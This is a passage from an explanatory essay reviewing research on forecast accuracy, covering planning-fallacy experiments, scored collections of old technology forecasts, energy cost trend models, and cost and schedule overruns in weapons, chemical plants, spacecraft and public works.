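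In their next experiment, 101 students imagined getting ready for a date after a run. They estimated 58 minutes when the question mentioned no steps, 74 when it mentioned taking off their running clothes, and 49 when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that mentioning an early step makes people picture more of the task in detail, because most of it is still ahead. In a third experiment, with 125 students, mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, made no significant difference. But that experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, since the average estimates were 65 minutes with the shower and 49 with no steps, a gap as large as the earlier one between 74 and 58.

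None of these students did the task, so the experiments can't show whether the longer estimates were more accurate. Kruger and Evans had people list the steps themselves, while Hadjichristidis and colleagues supplied them, much as a survey designer would for a panel of experts.

Another method is to estimate each step separately and add up the results. Forsyth and Burt (2008) found that the sum exceeded the estimate for the whole task. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019) report in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* that this reduced the error where people tended to underestimate, but made estimates too long where they were already about right. Anyone using the method needs to know in advance whether people tend to underestimate the task.

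Roy and colleagues found the same mismatch in memory. They had 381 people online listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then estimate how long each part and the whole session had taken. The session took 12.1 minutes. The typical estimate for the whole was too short, at 10.9 minutes, but the estimates for the parts were too long when added together. People who heard the news report first tended to overestimate its length, and they also gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole session. This suggests another explanation for why unpacking a task lengthens estimates: people tend to overestimate short tasks, and if they begin with a short part, that first estimate may raise the later ones, even if they don't remember any steps they had neglected.

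Replications have had mixed results. Roy and colleagues list six papers in which unpacking lengthened estimates and two in which it had no effect (Byram 1997 and Jørgensen 2004). Two later attempts also found no effect, one in 2021 with online workers and to-do lists and one in 2024 with getting ready for a date. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when people attributed the uncertainty to chance, but had not yet tested whether this affected the accuracy of their predictions. If Carney's finding holds, unpacking may have little effect on the estimates of experts who attribute their uncertainty about a discovery to missing knowledge.

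Related remedies have had mixed results. In 2004 Sanna and Schwarz reported that students overcame the planning fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). *Backward planning* (2016) had more success with asking people to plan from the finish back to the start. Participants who did so predicted later completion in its four experiments, and in the last one their predictions were also less biased.

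### Disputes over the cause

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect their past experience. To test this, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3%, and past experience 7%. That fits the theory, but students who did mention the past were no more likely to finish on time.

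A stronger test gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete the one-hour computer exercise, and the computer logged when they finished. Students who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments were still too optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time. However, their individual predictions were off by about as much, on average, as those in the other groups. They had also imagined a less favourable course of events, which may be why their predictions changed.

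A rival theory is that people do use the past but remember it as shorter than it was. Researchers can distinguish the two theories by changing people's memory of a duration and seeing whether their plans change with it. Washington University in St. Louis reported research of this kind, in which people relied heavily on remembered durations, which things like background music could distort. Faulty memory can't explain the computer exercise, though, because those students recalled that they usually finished about one day before a deadline, yet predicted that they would finish about four days before this one. Perhaps people use memory to judge how long a drive takes but neglect it when they judge how soon they will get round to a chore.

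People may also promise early dates to make a good impression. Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict when they would finish tasks in the coming week, and told half of them that the study would check the accuracy of their predictions. The bias was just as large in both halves, which counts against this explanation, but in another experiment people who made anonymous predictions showed no optimism. In *The Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier (2008) offers an economic account based on a different motive, in which people benefit from optimism because they enjoy looking forward to an early finish. On this view, people should plan worse when speed is rewarded. None of these experiments tests deliberate understatement by officials who need approval for a public project.

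In the last of the five studies, 123 other students predicted when members of the computer exercise's control group would finish. These observers expected 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the exercise had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Observers who saw only the other person's thoughts and plans still expected 8.0 days, so reading an optimistic plan did not make them optimistic. Observers may have given longer estimates because they were free of wishful thinking or because they imagined obstacles more readily, but the study's design can't separate these explanations. Their predictions were no more accurate than those of the people doing the work.

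### From assignments to discoveries

The computer exercise took about an hour, and students finished it about a week after hearing of it. They spent almost all of that week on other things, so they misjudged when they would get round to it. *Backward planning* also notes that predictions of completion dates are more prone to optimism than estimates of working time. Deadlines had a strong influence too. Among the 62 students in the second study whose academic tasks had a deadline, the correlation between finishing time and deadline was 0.82. Nobody can get a proof finished by setting a date, as a teacher can with an essay.

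Specialists rarely took part in these experiments. The main exception is a 1970 study by Kidd, cited by Kahneman and Tversky and by Buehler and colleagues, in which engineers consistently underestimated how long power station repairs and overhauls would take. Expertise evidently didn't prevent these underestimates, but the engineers, like the other participants, were forecasting work they knew how to do.

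The usual explanation of the planning fallacy is that people picture a plan and assume it will go smoothly. Researchers who do not yet have a method have no plan to picture, so they may underestimate the time to a discovery by less, or may even overestimate it.

Kahneman and Tversky treated predictions with hardly any relevant precedents, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, as a separate category. In their view, an expert making such a prediction can rely only on what is known about the problem itself.

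## Scored collections of past technology forecasts

Experts on new technologies often forecast decades ahead, which is too long for a laboratory experiment to cover. Researchers have instead collected forecasts from old books and reports, selected those specific enough to check, and counted how many came true.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts from industry and universities judge the list.

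*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how judges rated the forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a wrong prediction and 5 a ridiculous one. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that threshold. The scale mixes up how impressive a forecast was with whether it came true. If four judges gave a 1 and the other four a 3, the forecast would count as accurate even though half the panel thought it had not happened yet.

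The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. Among the worst were human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

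Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive by 2000, which would make them hugely overconfident. Their sentence is ambiguous, but a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports his reading. They gave those innovations roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five (17% to 83%), so the hundred "very likely" innovations should have had chances above 83%.

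### Scoring the date as well as the event

All hundred forecasts had the same deadline, so the ratings can't show how many years off the forecasters were. In a project for the US Defense Department, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked about 300 forecasts and scored dates too (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013). They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 thus succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

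*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more, even though the scoring rule allowed longer forecasts a larger error. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as continuing a measured trend, gave the most accurate dates, while the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

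A larger follow-up in 2012 started from 300 documents and checked 1,055 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

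*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Davidson worked, then applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and many concerned populations, economies or natural resources. Of the 435 forecasts that the researchers could check, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology and 18% for economics. It was about the same for forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years, although the rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts.

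The main analysis left out twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. The table also omits two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Event has a recorded date | Average error for those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
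| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, while a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time, so the data do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat a random guess. A statistical test found that experts did not do significantly worse than a guess, but that is not evidence that they did better, and 58 forecasts are too few to tell which did better.

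The report also concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. Fye and colleagues found the same for the technology forecasts they studied. But only 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins' analysis had an error measured in years. Some of the other 187 predicted that something would stay the same, so a miss could not be early or late. Others concerned events that had not happened yet, and leaving those out makes the forecasts look less optimistic than they were, as dropping the open milestones did in the ten invented forecasts. *Futurism's Track Record* reports its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists were much better at judging what would become feasible than when, and that their dates were often too early.

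### The RAND panel of 1964

All but one of the expert forecasts that Mullins checked came from a single 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. The aim is to pool what the experts know without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. This idea has some support, since the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong found that averaging experts' separate estimates gave markedly better forecasts than having them work together.

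Of the study's 61 checkable forecasts, 11 (18%) succeeded. Only a third of the expert forecasts in the table concerned events with a recorded date, the lowest share of the five methods, so these results do not support the earlier finding that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen. Most of the events the panel predicted had not happened. Those that had came about six years sooner than forecast, on average, so looking only at them would make the panel seem too cautious.

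Some forecasts were hard to score. The panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. It also expected armies to have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka, in use since 1942, already fit that description. In such cases, the researchers who checked the forecasts assumed they had misunderstood the panel.

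The gap between 17% for experts and 49% for quantitative trends is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of the two methods. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations, which can change without any new discovery, and many others came from a NASA study of space technology. The RAND panel was forecasting developments such as general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases and machines with a high IQ. Researchers would need forecasts of the same events to compare the methods fairly.

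Another long-range Delphi study did better, but its test was easier because participants did not have to name a date. In 1981 they judged which of 18 possible developments in mental health care would occur. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 judgements (72%) had proved right thirty years later. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

Someone who needs to know when a technology will arrive needs an accurate forecast, though defenders of such exercises sometimes argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a forecast need not be accurate to be successful. Other researchers have suggested that the consensus a panel reaches may be worth more than its predictions, which may be true for a ministry that wants its scientists to agree on priorities.

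### Information technologies and physical technologies

The highest score among the large collections is for forecasts of military technology. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged them. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system (TRL 8), put one on sale, or fielded one experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

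Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects. The 38 forecasts on sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Weapons that fire at visible targets were the lowest-scoring category, at 0.50.

The forecasts about physical technologies include two contradictory pairs. One source predicted aircraft with powerful lasers, while another predicted that no air or ground vehicle would have laser weapons. The second pair disagreed about electromagnetic guns. At least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong, which lowers the average, but dropping all four would raise the category's score to 0.72 at most, narrowing the gap without closing it.

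| Collection | Forecasts | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average rating of 2 or lower | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years | about 300 in all | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | (same project) | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | Within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Tested system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 |

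The different standards explain much of the spread. If a 1996 forecast predicted a military technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2003, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a full success, because the technology existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule, the same forecast would fail, because the technology arrived about ten years before the window opened. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". Standards can't explain why long-range technology forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in one project and 37% in another, because both used the same rule. The reason may be the mix of documents. Two NASA reports supplied 34 of the 152 successes in the later project, and NASA had some control over whether its own forecasts came true.

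The higher accuracy of information technology forecasts is more consistent across studies. It appears in the ratings of Kahn and Wiener's list and in the scores of the military forecasts. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data could not explain why. Albright thinks the reason is that in 1967 computing power was already growing steadily and its cost was steadily falling. Cheaper components let more people experiment, and the resulting improvements kept the trend going.

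A steady exponential trend, which human hibernation did not have, also limits how far a bad estimate throws off a forecast. Suppose an application needs a thousand times as much computing power as buyers can afford, and the amount they can afford doubles every two years. Closing that gap will take ten doublings, or about 20 years. If the forecaster has underestimated the required computing power by a factor of ten, the application arrives only six or seven years later than expected, because a little over three more doublings make up the difference.

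Some of the success in computing may also reflect caution. A forecast of widespread business computing by 2000 counts as a hit even if it came true in 1980, so people who underestimate progress in a fast-moving field can do well on forecasts with deadlines even if their dates are far too late. They also lose no points for technologies they failed to predict. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap in their own study and point out that missing an important technology can harm an army as much as expecting one that never comes.

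None of these collections records whether a forecast depended on an unsolved problem. Fye and colleagues came closest, because their nine attributes, as listed by New Space Economy, included a technology's maturity and complexity. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, but neither measures whether a necessary method was still unknown. A complex machine, for example, may need no new discovery. A technology's field is also an imperfect guide to whether it depends on an unsolved problem. In 1967, nobody knew how to make a human hibernate, but engineers already knew how to set off a nuclear explosion underground, and the main obstacles to using one for mining were fallout and public opposition.

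### Experts and trends on energy costs

Energy costs allow a fairer comparison because experts and simple models have forecast the same numbers. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured interviews or surveys in which specialists give a range of likely values. The study compared these with forecasts from four model-based methods, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

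The models follow two rules. In the general version of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount produced doubles. If that percentage (the learning rate) is 20%, a product that costs $100 after the first thousand units will cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

Costs in 2019 fell within the models' ranges much more often than within the experts', and the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs. All the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. In Meng and colleagues' new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

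An honest range for a trend can be surprisingly wide. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a constant average amount each year plus a random shock. They tested this on 53 technologies by making forecasts from earlier data and comparing them with what happened next. In the simplest version, where the shocks are independent, a forecaster who estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *t* years ahead has an error with variance

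*K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the trend itself. The second grows faster, and the two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back.

Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10% a year for ten years, with typical yearly shocks of 15%. If the trend continues, the cost will be 35% of its current level in another ten years. But the formula's typical error is about a factor of two, so there is only about a two-in-three chance that the cost will be between 18% and 68% of its current level. Farmer and Lafond also allow for links between successive shocks, which widen the range if good years tend to follow good years.

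Meng and colleagues attribute the general underestimation of progress mainly to policies and market changes that affected the whole energy sector. Neither experts nor curves fitted to earlier data could easily have accounted for these. Compounding may explain part of the experts' extra caution. An expert who knows every obstacle to the next improvement may assume that a cost will fall by 10% a year because that seems safer. If the cost actually falls by 15% a year, the forecast will be 77% too high after ten years.

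Wind power costs fell much further in the five years after a 2015 survey than the experts had predicted. In a new survey, described in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, they expected large further falls by 2050. But costs can also rise. Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, used offshore wind as a warning against relying on cost projections. Solar and onshore wind projects were also becoming moderately more expensive at the time, so it would have been wrong to assume that experts were still too pessimistic in those years.

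Having experts correct a trend does not reliably improve the forecast. Mullins cites an older study in which quantitative forecasts became less accurate after experts reviewed and modified them. It may work better to ask experts about something they can judge directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, instead of estimating its future cost. Researchers then match those ratings with the learning rates of similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs.

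These methods need a product already in production, or at least a design that experts can rate. A technology that nobody knows how to build yet has no price to extrapolate. Even when a technology is in early production, there may be too little data to extrapolate from. *The structure of technological learning*, on machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible models with the same learning rate gave very different projections. The finding that trends forecast better than experts therefore applies only to how quickly existing technologies get cheaper.

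Extrapolating a trend does not guarantee accuracy either. The writer Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, criticises Ray Kurzweil for rounding trends up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was increasing by almost half a year every year and would be increasing by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual annual increase at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

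### Whether the old records teach anything

Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study because the earlier ones were hard to learn from, but then found that it had many of the same problems. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons why so little can be learned from old forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and even precise ones can be hard to check. For instance, one forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years, and what counted as a city was open to argument.

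Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no simple baseline either, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser does not find the random-guess comparisons in the two Defense Department-style studies convincing. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers.

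Another problem is that nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a method that looks better may only have had easier questions, as with the urban populations and the RAND panel. The last problem is that the old forecasters had different training and different questions from the people now making decisions. This is serious for timelines that depend on discoveries, because a hit rate that combines forecasts of population growth with forecasts of high-IQ machines is a poor base rate for either.

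Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour people known for good forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored the fiction. It rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient prediction with no trend behind it.

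| Writer | All predictions at least 30 years ahead | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to read documents and look at photographs, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that there would be robots all over Mars by about 1983. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, less so by Clarke, and hardly at all by Heinlein. He thought the record was good enough to justify taking careful forecasts about AI seriously.

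The percentages exclude predictions that Arb scored as ambiguous or near misses. Counting those as wrong lowers the figures for all predictions to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Individual scores are also open to dispute. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb for seven of the ten predictions both found, and its scores were generally harsher.

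Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. Among those with enough clear predictions to score, the accuracy rates were 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86%, yet Luu's 7% comes from grading the list that one of them had cited. A hit rate can therefore depend as much on the grader as on the forecaster. In Luu's sample, people with deep knowledge of a field did better than those who applied one big idea to everything, but Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, which weakens that comparison.

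Karnofsky distinguishes overconfidence from a lack of foresight. Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence was far too high, but they were right about nearly half of their hundred innovations, which is respectable if many of them were far from obvious. Someone in 1967 could still have used their list by assigning lower probabilities to the innovations on it.

This defence applies better to predictions of whether a technology will arrive than to predictions of when. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, concerned technology, and had a definite date. Of those, 11 were right, 7 wrong, and 7 ambiguous or near misses.

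## Cost and schedule records of large programmes

Government programmes are a more direct test than old forecasts of whether unsolved problems make estimates worse. Their managers must give an official first estimate of cost and finishing date, and often rate how mature each technology is at the start. Researchers can then check whether programmes that began with unproven technology had more cost growth and schedule slip, the amounts by which the actual or latest cost and finishing date exceed the first estimate. For weapons, chemical plants and spacecraft, they generally did. But ordinary railway and dam projects also overrun by a lot, so unsolved problems can't be the only cause.

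### American weapons

For *Best Practices* (1999), auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress, followed 23 technologies into new products. Nineteen were in five weapon programmes, and the other four were at Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. The auditors asked managers what technology readiness level (TRL) each technology had reached when it joined its programme.

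The Army began developing an antiarmor munition, designed to find tanks by sound and heat, when one key technology was at technology readiness level (TRL) 2 and four were at TRL 3. Its cost grew by 88% and its schedule slipped by 62%. The Comanche helicopter started with five technologies at TRLs 3 to 5. Its cost grew by 101% and its schedule slipped by 120%. A Hughes satellite with solar cells at TRL 6 and a Jaguar car with two technologies at TRL 8 had no overruns.

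These four products are weak evidence on their own. Both failures were weapons, and both successes were commercial products from companies GAO had picked because they were known for developing products quickly. GAO also attributes much of Comanche's trouble to changes in its scope, funding and pace. Two other weapon programmes, a submarine and a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, had so far avoided problems with their key technologies and were within 15% of their estimates, but it was too early to judge them. The amphibious vehicle later overran badly, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

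GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) offers a fairer comparison, since all 52 programmes it covers were weapons programmes. Development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in programmes that started with immature technologies and by 4.8% in those that started with mature ones. The cost per unit had grown by nearly 27% in the first group and less than 1% in the second. Only a tenth of the programmes started with mature technologies, so the 4.8% comes from about five programmes at most.

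GAO called a technology mature only if someone had shown it working in the conditions of actual use. The Defense Department accepted a test in similar conditions, one step lower on the scale. By the department's standard, 23% of programmes started with mature technologies, and their development costs grew by 18.8%, compared with 34.6% for the rest. If these are simple averages, the programmes that met only the department's standard must have overrun by roughly 30 to 37%, about as much as those that met neither. There are too few cases to tell whether the extra step matters a great deal or whether a handful of unusually well-run programmes produced the 4.8% growth among those that met GAO's standard.

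Schedules slipped by a smaller percentage than costs grew. In 26 of the programmes, development costs had risen by 37% in total, while the average time to deliver a first usable system had risen by 17%, from 112 to 131 months. Many of these programmes were unfinished, and earlier ones suggest that more growth was to come. In 29 programmes that had completed development, costs had grown by 28.3%, and about 70% of that growth came after the main design review, roughly halfway through development.

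The Pentagon still starts programmes with immature technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes with a planned cost of over $2.4 trillion. The department's fast-track path is meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they started. Auditors examined eight current programmes and found that seven still had technologies that needed more development. The department accepted GAO's recommendation that such programmes start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. These counts show how common the practice is but don't provide a new estimate of the overruns that follow.

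### Military aircraft and missiles of the 1950s

Researchers linked novelty to overruns before anyone used TRLs. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), Marshall and Meckling of the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, compared early and late estimates of production costs for 22 American military aircraft and missiles. They divided the latest estimate by the earliest, so a factor of 2 means the expected cost doubled.

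Costs rose by an average factor of 6.5, or 4.1 without one missile whose cost rose almost 58-fold. Two analysts separately corrected the figures for inflation and for changes in the number of units ordered, which lowered the average for all 22 systems to 3.2 in one version and 2.4 in the other. Technical experts rated how large an advance each system required.

| Technical advance | Systems | Average cost factor (two versions) | Range across both versions |
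|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 and 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 and 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 and 3.4 | 0.8 to 14.7 |

The more ambitious systems had larger overruns, and the size of those overruns varied much more. Four of the ten had almost no cost growth, but for three of those the earliest available estimate came fairly late in development, when engineers already knew more about the design. The link between ambition and overruns may also look stronger than it was if the experts knew which systems had run into trouble and remembered those as the ambitious ones.

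Marshall and Meckling could also compare predicted and actual dates for ten of the 22 systems. These systems took an average of 1.5 times as long as predicted, with a range from 1.1 to 2.5. The average delay was two years and the longest was five. They report that date estimates, like cost estimates, were more accurate for less ambitious projects.

Contractors can trade cost, date and performance against one another. If a guidance system doesn't work, the contractor can hire more engineers, deliver late or settle for a less accurate missile. The Air Force insisted on performance, so contractors usually let costs rise and dates slip. A forecast that gives a date without a budget and a performance requirement is hard to prove wrong, because someone can usually meet the date by spending more or accepting worse performance.

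### Pioneer process plants

RAND later studied civilian technology for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know how far to trust cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants. In *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) found that errors in the estimates depended mainly on the same three things in every type of system they examined: how well engineers had defined the system when they made the estimate, how much it changed afterwards, and how much new technology it contained.

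*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) compared 106 cost estimates for 40 chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada with the plants' final costs. Most of the plants used some technology that was new at commercial scale. Estimates made during research averaged 49% of the final cost. The average rose to 62% and then 78% as companies defined the project and began detailed engineering, and reached 93% for the last estimates. The industry usually assumed that even the earliest estimates would be right on average and within 40% of the final cost.

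Merrow and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts the estimate as a fraction of the final cost:

estimate / final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297*N* − 0.0213*I* − 0.0114*C* + 0.00111*L* − *dP*

- *N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on commercially unproven technology.
- *I* rates the difficulties that engineers had with impurities during development, from 0 to 5.
- *C* is the number of linked process steps.
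- *L* is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate includes.
- *P* rates how poorly defined the project is, from 2 to 8.
- *d* is 0.0401 if the process has already run at or near commercial scale, and 0.0636 if it is still in research and development.

Suppose two companies each make an early cost estimate for a five-step plant, with *I* = 2, *L* = 33 and *P* = 6. One uses only proven technology. The equation predicts that its estimate will be 82% of the final cost, so the plant will cost about 22% more than estimated. The other company is still developing its process and plans to spend 60% of the money on unproven technology. The equation predicts that its estimate will be only half the final cost. A vague plan therefore leads to some underestimation even when the technology is proven, and to much more when it isn't.

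The equation accounts for an impressive 83% of the variation in accuracy. Some of that fit may be luck, because Merrow and colleagues tried many possible measures, chose the ones that fitted best, and did not test the equation on other plants. The 106 estimates also give less evidence than 106 separate plants would, since some plants had as many as five estimates each. Companies chose which plants to submit, although RAND asked them not to pick a plant just because it had gone over budget.

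Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 also failed to reach 85% of their design capacity in the second half of their first year, and ten produced half their capacity or less. Plants with more new process steps did worse (correlation −0.67). A forecaster could have predicted such a plant's opening date correctly and still been wrong about when the technology would work as intended.

### Spacecraft

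In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programmes with the TRL of each at the start. The last column of the table comes from the curve they fitted to the largest schedule slip at each level.

| TRL at start | Average schedule slip | Largest slip, according to the fitted curve |
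|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | about 210% |
| 5 | 57% | about 120% |
| 6 | 20% | about 67% |
| 7 | 19% | about 38% |
| 8 | 7% | about 21% |

Another curve describes the average slip as 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL), so starting one level lower multiplies the average slip by about 1.75. The curve explains 94% of the variation in the five averages, but fitting five averages is much easier than predicting 28 individual programmes. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the on-time programmes with low TRLs had allowed generous margins from the start, but they could not check.

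Each programme's TRL is an average of its components' levels, weighted by their share of the cost and then rounded down. This weighting makes sense if expensive components cause most of the delay, but an unsolved problem in a cheap component, such as a small valve that nobody knows how to make, can stop the whole programme while barely lowering the average. The sample also includes no programmes that started below TRL 4, so the average slip of 270% at TRL 2 is an extrapolation.

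### Overruns with nothing to discover

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg is best known for studying projects whose builders already know how to do the work. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the actual costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates governments had when they decided to build. Adjusted for inflation, costs exceeded the estimates on nearly nine in ten projects, and the average overrun was 28%.

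| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Build More Large Dams?*, studied 245 large dams and found that construction took 44% longer than planned on average. Costs were 96% over the estimates on average, but the median overrun was 27%, because a few dams with very large overruns raised the average.

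Railways built with familiar methods overran by more, on average, than weapons that began with immature technologies. But this comparison may understate the effect of immaturity, because a government may decide to build a railway at an earlier stage of planning than when the Pentagon makes its first full estimate for a weapon. Comparing similar projects is safer, and in each of the main studies the more novel ones did worse. The aircraft and missiles that Marshall and Meckling classed as small advances overran by 30 to 40%, much like railways and bridges, while those they classed as large advances overran by 240 to 400%.

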